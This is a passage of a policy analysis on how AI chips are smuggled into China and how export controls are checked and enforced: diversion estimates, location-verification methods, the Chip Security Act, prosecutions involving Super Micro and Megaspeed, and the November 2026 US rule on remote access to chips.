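The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been diverted to China. The first began with chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases, arriving at a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold, then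 added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, giving about 700,000.

The largest uncertainty is the share of diverted chips that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts at about a quarter. Suppose they have correctly identified 200,000 diverted H100-equivalents. The true total is 800,000 if they detect 25 per cent of diverted chips, 250,000 if they detect 80 per cent, and 2 million if they detect 10 per cent.

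| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first row comes from CNAS (2025), and the second from the comparison in Epoch AI's report. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate on the CNAS method.

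Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though it could also reflect differences in how countries classify and value goods. C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its count was almost certainly too low (C4ADS, 2026).

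None of these figures includes Chinese companies' remote use of chips that stay abroad, which is a separate problem.

### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could put into practice within about a year. They rate each method's strength and how much access it needs. They describe costs but don't rate them, so the cost column below summarizes their descriptions.

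| Method | Main cost | Intrusiveness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low if software reads them | Low | Low |
| On-site inspection | High, for travel and staff | High | High |
| Video from fixed cameras | Equipment and installation | Moderate, during installation | Medium |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Staff time during the tour | Moderate | Medium |
| Random return requests | Shipping and secure storage | Moderate | High |
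| Timing a chip's reply | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Low | High |
| Enhanced KYC checks | Research into owners, partly automated | Low | Medium |
| KYC audits | Auditors' time | Low | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Local expertise | Low | Low |
| Audits of cloud customers' computing | Reports twice a year | Moderate | Medium |

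The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. "High" means that a method would be difficult to evade, even for a company backed by a government.

#### Documents and inspections

An auditor can take a random sample of chips and follow each through the licence, purchase order, export filing, waybill and warehouse receipt. A mismatch in quantities or names is a reason to investigate. But a moderately competent smuggler can forge these documents, and the trail often ends at the first foreign resale. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

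An inspector who visits a site needs a list of the chips that should be there. BIS's export filings show everything a customer has ever received, but not what it holds now. Pre-approved foreign data centres already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending this duty to every large buyer seems inexpensive, and it would make all the other checks more useful.

Video is cheaper than a visit and can cover more sites, but it gives weaker evidence. An auditor might use it for routine checks and save visits for risky exports or sites where something looks wrong.

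#### Asking for a chip back

With random return requests, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would pick chip serial numbers and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A courier company would carry the chips, and officials would check and return them. A chip that had left the country would be unlikely to arrive in time.

The number of requests can be small. If a customer has diverted 10 per cent of its chips, 29 random requests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip:

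1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.95

The disruption would also be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. BIS could lend the owner a spare while it examined a chip. However, the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so the scheme might at first cover only Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS would also need a register of who owns each chip, and foreign resellers would have to keep it up to date.

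#### Checking the buyer

Exporters already collect a customer's name, address and financial statements. For risky sales, an enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) check would also cover the customer's owners, directors, data-centre addresses and intended use of the chips, and compare the names with the US government's lists of restricted companies. This can stop a bad sale before the chips leave, but it doesn't show what the customer does afterwards.

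A know-your-customer (KYC) audit checks whether an exporter vetted its customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require exporters to report any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year, then compare those reports with export filings. If the filings showed a large customer that an exporter had not reported, BIS could question that exporter.

The last two methods are checks on how chips are used. In the first, an auditor might question why a small biology laboratory wants thousands of chips, though a front company can invent a business that would need them. In the second, auditors would add up the computing each cloud customer received. This would matter most if BIS limited how much computing foreign cloud companies could sell.

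### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because its signals can be forged and often can't get through a data centre's walls (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

The check starts at a "landmark", a trusted server in a known place. As in attestation, the landmark sends the chip a random number to sign. It then measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

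Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond allows a distance of at most 100 km:

maximum distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, just across the water from a landmark in Singapore. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of Singapore. It is therefore not in China, because Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled by radio, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the chip would be within 300 km.

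If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Hainan and much of southern China. It could also still be in Johor on a slow connection. Timing the chip's reply to a second landmark may show which is true.

| Landmark | Reply time | Maximum distance | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 milliseconds | 200 km | No |
| Singapore | 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes |
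| Jakarta | 12 milliseconds | 1,200 km | No, because Hainan is about 2,700 km from Jakarta |

A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip, often because the signal took an indirect route. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which applies the method to rented chips, notes that internet pings often take such routes, which makes the calculated area larger than necessary. The time the chip needs to sign its reply also enlarges the area. Regulators can reduce the problem by placing more landmarks near the countries that worry them.

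IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* described timing as the most promising way to check a chip's location. Engineers have since built a rudimentary timing check for the H100, and Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips.

The check has several gaps. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't reply, so BIS would learn of a diversion in transit only when the chip failed to appear at its destination. A chip may also fail to reply because it is broken. A chip in the right building may have a new owner or a forbidden user, and the reply time doesn't show what the chip is being used for. The result also depends on the landmarks reporting correct times and on nobody extracting the chip's key.

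#### Recognising the chip itself

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to avoid relying on a key that an attacker might extract. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip behave slightly differently. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they do so. The order depends on the chip and on a starting number that the inspector chooses, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

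They rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers. Using eight recorded runs per chip for each number, they identified the chip that produced a new run 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from two new runs, they were right every time, although the 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to 98.5 per cent.

Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling millions apart. Tee and Happel also haven't shown that the fingerprints survive transport, ageing or large changes in temperature, or that nobody can imitate a chip with software.

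Timing also makes it hard to locate a chip by its fingerprint. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in the chip's distance would be 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. For now, the fingerprint seems more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for locating it.

### The Chip Security Act

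The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to check for diversion. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, so Commerce could choose inspections and never require a location check.

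Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random and that a year is too long. The first objection is good, but Commerce could address it with rules requiring some visits at short notice.

In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other chip-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico). By 8 December, the House text of the defence bill included all three, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match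 Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, summarising Bloomberg). The Act was not yet law, and its final wording could differ from the committee's version.

#### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives told him the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

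Foster's account is one supporter's recollection, but it is consistent with the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work. It is better evidence against the objection that location checks are infeasible than against the objection that they are untested. Nobody has run them on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat them, and a company that can build a feature may not be able to make it secure. The bill allows for this, since Commerce could start with inspections and add location checks once they had passed a large trial. Cost is a weak objection, because even at $12.5 million a year, the landmark network would cost about 2.5 per cent of the value of the servers that prosecutors say one group diverted in a few weeks of 2025.

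### Two tests of enforcement

#### Super Micro

That group is at the centre of a March 2026 indictment, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder and senior executive Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and an outside broker. They did not charge the company.

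According to the indictment, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim to be the final user. A logistics firm then repacked many of the servers and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of the servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that the defendants deceived the company's own auditors and government inspectors about where the servers were.

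These are accusations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. If they are true, the buyer's size should have raised suspicion, because prosecutors say it had no capacity to store or use so many servers. The case would also show that an exporter's own checks are unreliable when a senior person there is part of the scheme. An outside auditor would have had less reason to trust the paperwork.

Charges came about ten months after the May 2025 shipments, a typical delay. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using mobile networks to authorise chips, describes two other California cases, including the October 2026 arrest of a server company's owner over more than $300 million of equipment. In each case, investigators pieced together the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, by which time a buyer could have trained several models.

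#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI used. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 might have been in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia didn't count. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

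If all 50,000 had left, they would have been 37 per cent of the total. Seven random return requests would then have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

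Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Commerce's inquiry into Megaspeed stalled after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). Commerce replied that it had acted "strictly by the book" (Public Trust Tracker, 2026, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*).

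On 8 December, prosecutors linked the two cases. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Liaw, the Taiwan manager and a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, for conspiring to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who was ordering the servers, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed was not one of the three defendants. Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate, so its list of alleged diversions counts some servers twice if both cases involve them.

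#### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House lawmakers at the start of a closed interview on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the day he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The committee's Republican majority said Huang could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

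Two days later, he publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

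| Question | Allegation | Denial or reply | Established by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Super Micro defendants divert servers? | Prosecutors say they conspired to send billions of dollars' worth to China | The law presumes them innocent | No verdict |
| Did Megaspeed's chips go to China? | Prosecutors say the conspirators diverted servers partly for Megaspeed | Huang said he had not believed it was diverting chips | No court finding |
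| Did Nvidia break the law? | Some senators accuse it of putting profit before security | Nvidia says it complied and blocked Megaspeed voluntarily | No charge or finding against Nvidia in these cases |
| Did Commerce drop its inquiry under pressure? | Unnamed officials say it stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened | Commerce says it followed the rules | The Justice Department took over, but the reason is disputed |

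Huang's admission that smuggling happens doesn't establish that Nvidia had knowledge of it in the legal sense. That depends on which warning signs its staff saw before June 2025 and whether they asked about them. Commerce's request for records in May was an obvious sign, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. But Nvidia points out that BIS never put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies or sent an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for it. If officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, such a letter would have removed any doubt about what Nvidia knew. The letter might also have warned the suspects, but that risk would justify a delay of weeks and hardly one of a year.

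The two departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. This shows that prosecutors take the problem seriously, but not what share of smuggling they catch.

### Too few inspectors

The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. The servers in the Super Micro indictment were worth more than five times that, and BIS also has to police many other goods. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they don't expect the extra money to close the gap.

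Inspections need a lot of staff. Suppose 200 foreign data centres hold large numbers of controlled chips, and BIS wants to visit each twice a year. If each visit takes three people a week, including travel and the report, the visits would take 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 26 full-time inspectors. The inspectors would also need to speak the local languages and have permission from each host country.

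Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to share this work. No such system exists yet. The auditors would inspect sites, review customer checks and upload their reports in a standard form. If BIS itself followed up one in ten of the auditors' visits, it would need fewer than three full-time inspectors for these sites. BIS would still decide on licences and penalties.

BIS could keep auditors independent of the exporters they check by assigning them at random, charging exporters a standard fee and repeating some audits without warning. It should also withdraw accreditation from auditors who miss obvious diversions. Auditors would have no power to search a foreign warehouse, so an exporter would have to make access a condition of the sale and refuse further orders from any customer that denied it.

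## Controlling computing power rented from another country

A developer in Shanghai can train a model on controlled chips in another country by sending its code and data over the internet and downloading the finished model. The chips stay in the data centre named on their export licence, so they would pass every inspection and location check.

Renting computing power from another country was generally legal until November 2026, because opinions issued by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2009 and 2014 had excluded computing capacity supplied through the cloud from the export regulations (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 client note from the law firm Wiley). Chinese companies could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them by the hour in Malaysia or Thailand. In May 2026 the US government moved to close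 a related gap involving Chinese firms' overseas units (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), but renting remained legal.

Renting is easier to control than smuggling in one respect, because the provider can cut the customer off. But the provider has to do this before training ends, because after that the customer could download the finished model in minutes over a fast connection.

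### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could get advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none. Most other countries were in the middle tier, and each would generally have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years, with extra allowances for approved companies. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models.

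The caps would have limited remote use indirectly, because a data centre can't rent out chips it couldn't import. But they would have applied whether the customer was a Chinese AI company or a local hospital.

Governments in the middle tier resented their ranking. Poland, for example, was in the middle tier while Germany was in the top one, although both belong to the European Union. Microsoft and other companies warned that the caps would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

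According to Morrison Foerster, the formal rescission took another 18 months, during which companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed most of the scheme, including the export category for model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of an older provision that applies US export law to foreign-made chips relying on American technology.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

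The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a lot of computing power to certain companies. It doesn't treat the computing itself as an export. The bureau will consider applications case by case. The rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

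#### Which customers count

The test is whether the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese, but a Singapore company with a few Chinese shareholders doesn't unless one of them is its ultimate parent.

Data centres must nevertheless investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in these countries. This duty is wider than the headquarters test. For example, a 30 per cent Chinese stake may not trigger the licence requirement, but it is a good reason to ask who makes the decisions.

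#### How much computing power counts

The limit is a total of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. It applies to the size of the rented cluster, not the length of the rental, so a Chinese developer could rent a cluster slightly below the limit for as long as it liked.

The rule is less clear about whose use an operator has to add up. Its introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate limit on access for Chinese and other covered companies. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s, only their combined use exceeds the limit. A cautious operator would count them together until BIS clarifies this.

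Sites also count together if they are "linked data centers", meaning they share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. This stops an operator from splitting one cluster between two buildings so that they count separately. The rule works less well if a customer rents 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. With good enough connections, those 7,500 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 39 days at 40 per cent of full speed. The sites would hardly need to be connected to answer users' questions.

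#### Changes of use and existing services

The rule also applies if a data centre imports chips for local customers and later starts renting too many of them to a Chinese company. The owner, operator or other party responsible for the transfer then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Without this provision, an operator could import chips for a local customer and rent them to a Chinese company a month later.

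A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough, so an operator that applies promptly could still be in breach if the decision is slow. Public comments close only 29 days before the deadline, which leaves little time to adjust the rule.

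Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements open to dispute. Operators had good reason to rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. BIS should at least let operators that apply promptly continue until it decides on their applications.

#### The exception for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social-media users, do not need a licence because BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exception lets Chinese retailers and social-media companies keep serving foreign customers from nearby data centres.

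It will be difficult to check that a customer uses rented chips only for recommender systems, because large internet companies often train chatbots as well and can use the same chips for both. A power meter that detects training wouldn't be enough, because recommender systems need training too. A licence exemption could require the customer to run its recommender on separate machines and keep records of the software on them.

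#### Five countries with a stricter rule

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. The requirement applies whatever the exporter knows about the final customer, so BIS can examine an order before the chips leave.

Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. Amazon could therefore supply its own data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for one. American companies may be easier for BIS to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage. The remote-access rule still applies to them, so they can't rent unlimited computing power to Chinese customers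 abroad.

The rule apparently doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because nobody exports them. A Chinese company could still rent those chips from a data centre in Virginia unless another restriction applied. The dormant 2024 proposal on identity checks would have covered such foreign customers.

### A Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer

Suppose a Singapore company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents 1,000 H100s to a subsidiary of a Chinese firm. At 15,824 TPP each, the chips total 15.8 million TPP, about a third above the limit.

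| Question for the operator | Answer in this case | What it may be unable to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover the chips? | Yes | Little, since it can inspect them |
| Did the chips need a licence to enter Malaysia? | Generally yes if they were shipped after the rule took effect, because the owner isn't American | Whether an earlier reseller broke the rules |
| Where is the customer's ultimate parent? | China | Who controls a parent that hides behind nominees |
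| Is the total above 12,000,000 TPP? | Yes | Whether the customer also rents through other names or combines several sites |
| Does the recommender exception apply? | Only if the work is for a commercial recommender system | What the chips are computing |
| When did the service begin? | If before 19 November, the operator needs a licence by 17 February; if later, it needs one before starting | Whether a reseller was already serving the same firm |

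In this example the operator already knows that its customer belongs to a Chinese firm, which is the most important fact. It would have more trouble if the contract were with an apparently independent start-up in Singapore. That start-up might keep 200 of the H100s and rent the other 800 to a company in Beijing. Those 800 chips total 12.7 million TPP, and the rule covers indirect access, so the arrangement would still exceed the limit.

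The operator could ask for the start-up's ownership records and customer list, and forbid it to sublet without permission. It could also ask why a company with four employees needs 1,000 chips. But the start-up could lie, and its customer list might include another shell company. Police powers don't always solve this problem quickly. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025, and in November 2026 it was still trying to find out who used the chips Megaspeed had bought, according to Wong Pei Ting (2026), *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

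An operator that makes reasonable checks and has no warning signs probably lacks "knowledge" of a forbidden use. Once it learns that diversion is highly probable, it can't keep serving the customer just because the customer has signed a denial.

If the customer really is Chinese and doesn't qualify for the exception, the operator can apply for a licence, end the service or reduce it. Cutting the order to 750 H100s would bring the total down to 11.9 million TPP. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the operator would lose about $4.4 million of the $17.5 million it earns from the customer each year. On the cautious reading of the limit, it would then have room for only eight more H100s for all its other Chinese customers.

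### Enforcing an American rule abroad

#### Other governments' cooperation

BIS can refuse a foreign operator its next shipment of chips, but it can't search the operator's offices without help. The threat of refusal should work on a growing cloud company, which needs new chips every year. It is weaker against a shell company that plans to train one model and disappear.

Singapore won't enforce the US rule itself. Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials make checks there and promised action against companies that misuse Singapore to evade the controls. It seems sensible for American officials to check compliance with American rules while Singapore prosecutes false declarations and other offences under its own laws.

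Investigators who relied on sales records alone would look in the wrong places. According to figures from 2025, Singapore accounts for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips are used there. Most go directly from the supplier to another country.

Malaysia has a similar problem. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia chips, questioning how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that such a list would help officials track shipments. BIS could provide much of this information from its export filings, though it would need to protect trade secrets and ongoing investigations.

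Malaysia has found it easier to act against named companies. On 23 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List, so suppliers need licences to supply them, which officials will probably refuse. Malaysia then told operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease space to or do business with these firms. An operator can check its customers against seven names in minutes, much faster than it can find every customer's ultimate parent.

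#### Hidden ownership

The Entity List can also miss sister companies and subsidiaries. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a separate rule extending the list's restrictions to some affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company may be able to continue through an unlisted affiliate, unless another control applies.

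The remote-access rule's parent-company test covers these affiliates only if their ultimate parent is in an embargoed country. If a blacklisted Singapore company has a Singaporean ultimate parent, for example, the test doesn't cover its affiliates. BIS could close this gap by ending the suspension, though operators would then have to investigate many more owners. A public register of affiliates would save each operator from repeating the same research.

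#### Conflicts with local law

A foreign operator may have signed a two-year contract with a Chinese customer before the rule existed. Ending the contract could make it liable for damages unless the contract allows for changes in export law. Privacy law may also restrict what the operator can tell BIS about the customer's owners. An operator with business in China also risks a lawsuit under a 2021 Chinese law that allows companies to sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against them.

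New contracts can deal with some of this by letting the operator suspend service if it can't get a licence. Governments could also agree on which customer records American officials may see. Neither step removes the conflict if China orders a company not to comply.

#### Moving to other chips

Chinese customers could instead rent data centres full of Huawei chips. They couldn't all switch soon, because Huawei's share of the market is small and its chips are in demand in China. But a rule that makes Chinese customers' access to American chips unreliable gives Huawei a more certain market and a reason to expand production.

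Continued renting would keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, who could monitor them and cut them off. It would also let those developers build stronger models today. Case-by-case licensing is a compromise if BIS grants some licences, for example to customers that accept monitoring and agree not to train frontier models. If BIS refuses almost every application, the rule will be a ban in practice, and Chinese developers will have a stronger incentive to switch away from American suppliers.

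#### Threats against countries

BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its responses could include import restrictions, new chip-licensing requirements, a lower status for the country in the US export-control system and action against individual companies. These threats give governments that profit from data centres a reason to take complaints seriously.

Restrictions on a whole country could also punish it for things its government can't see. Singapore asked the United States for information during its Megaspeed investigation, but Lawrence Wong said that "not all of it was forthcoming". The United States should first share the evidence it can and give the other government time to respond. If officials there then refused to act, restrictions on the whole country would be easier to justify. But such restrictions would also hurt honest local companies, so suspending sales to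 the operators involved is usually the better first step.

### How governments and companies reacted

Malaysia has tried to satisfy both Washington and Chinese investors. Johari told data-centre operators to comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked the United States to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The question about third parties matters because a data centre may rent space or machines to another cloud company and never deal with the final user.

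The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia could accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. But he rejected any attempt to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His remarks mostly concern chip production and don't make clear whether Chinese companies may rent Nvidia chips in Johor.

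Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to get funding. An unnamed former project manager guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never be built. Data centres that don't depend on Chinese customers should be less affected.

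China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries. It called for talks but promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The two countries' trade truce is due to end in January, so the rule could become part of a wider bargain. Operators would then find it harder to know whether a costly change to their business will still be necessary in a few months.

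### China's own draft controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until China finalizes the list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

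A Malaysian company could therefore send questions to a Chinese model running in China without a Chinese export licence, though the developer might need one to install the same restricted model in Malaysia. China would keep control over the technology while its companies continued to sell services abroad. The United States took a very different approach in June, when it treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's models as requiring an export licence.

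The two sets of controls could apply to the same project. If a Chinese developer rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a restricted model for local customers, the data centre could need an American licence for the computing power, and the developer could need a Chinese licence for the model. Either government could then stop the service, even if Malaysia had approved it.
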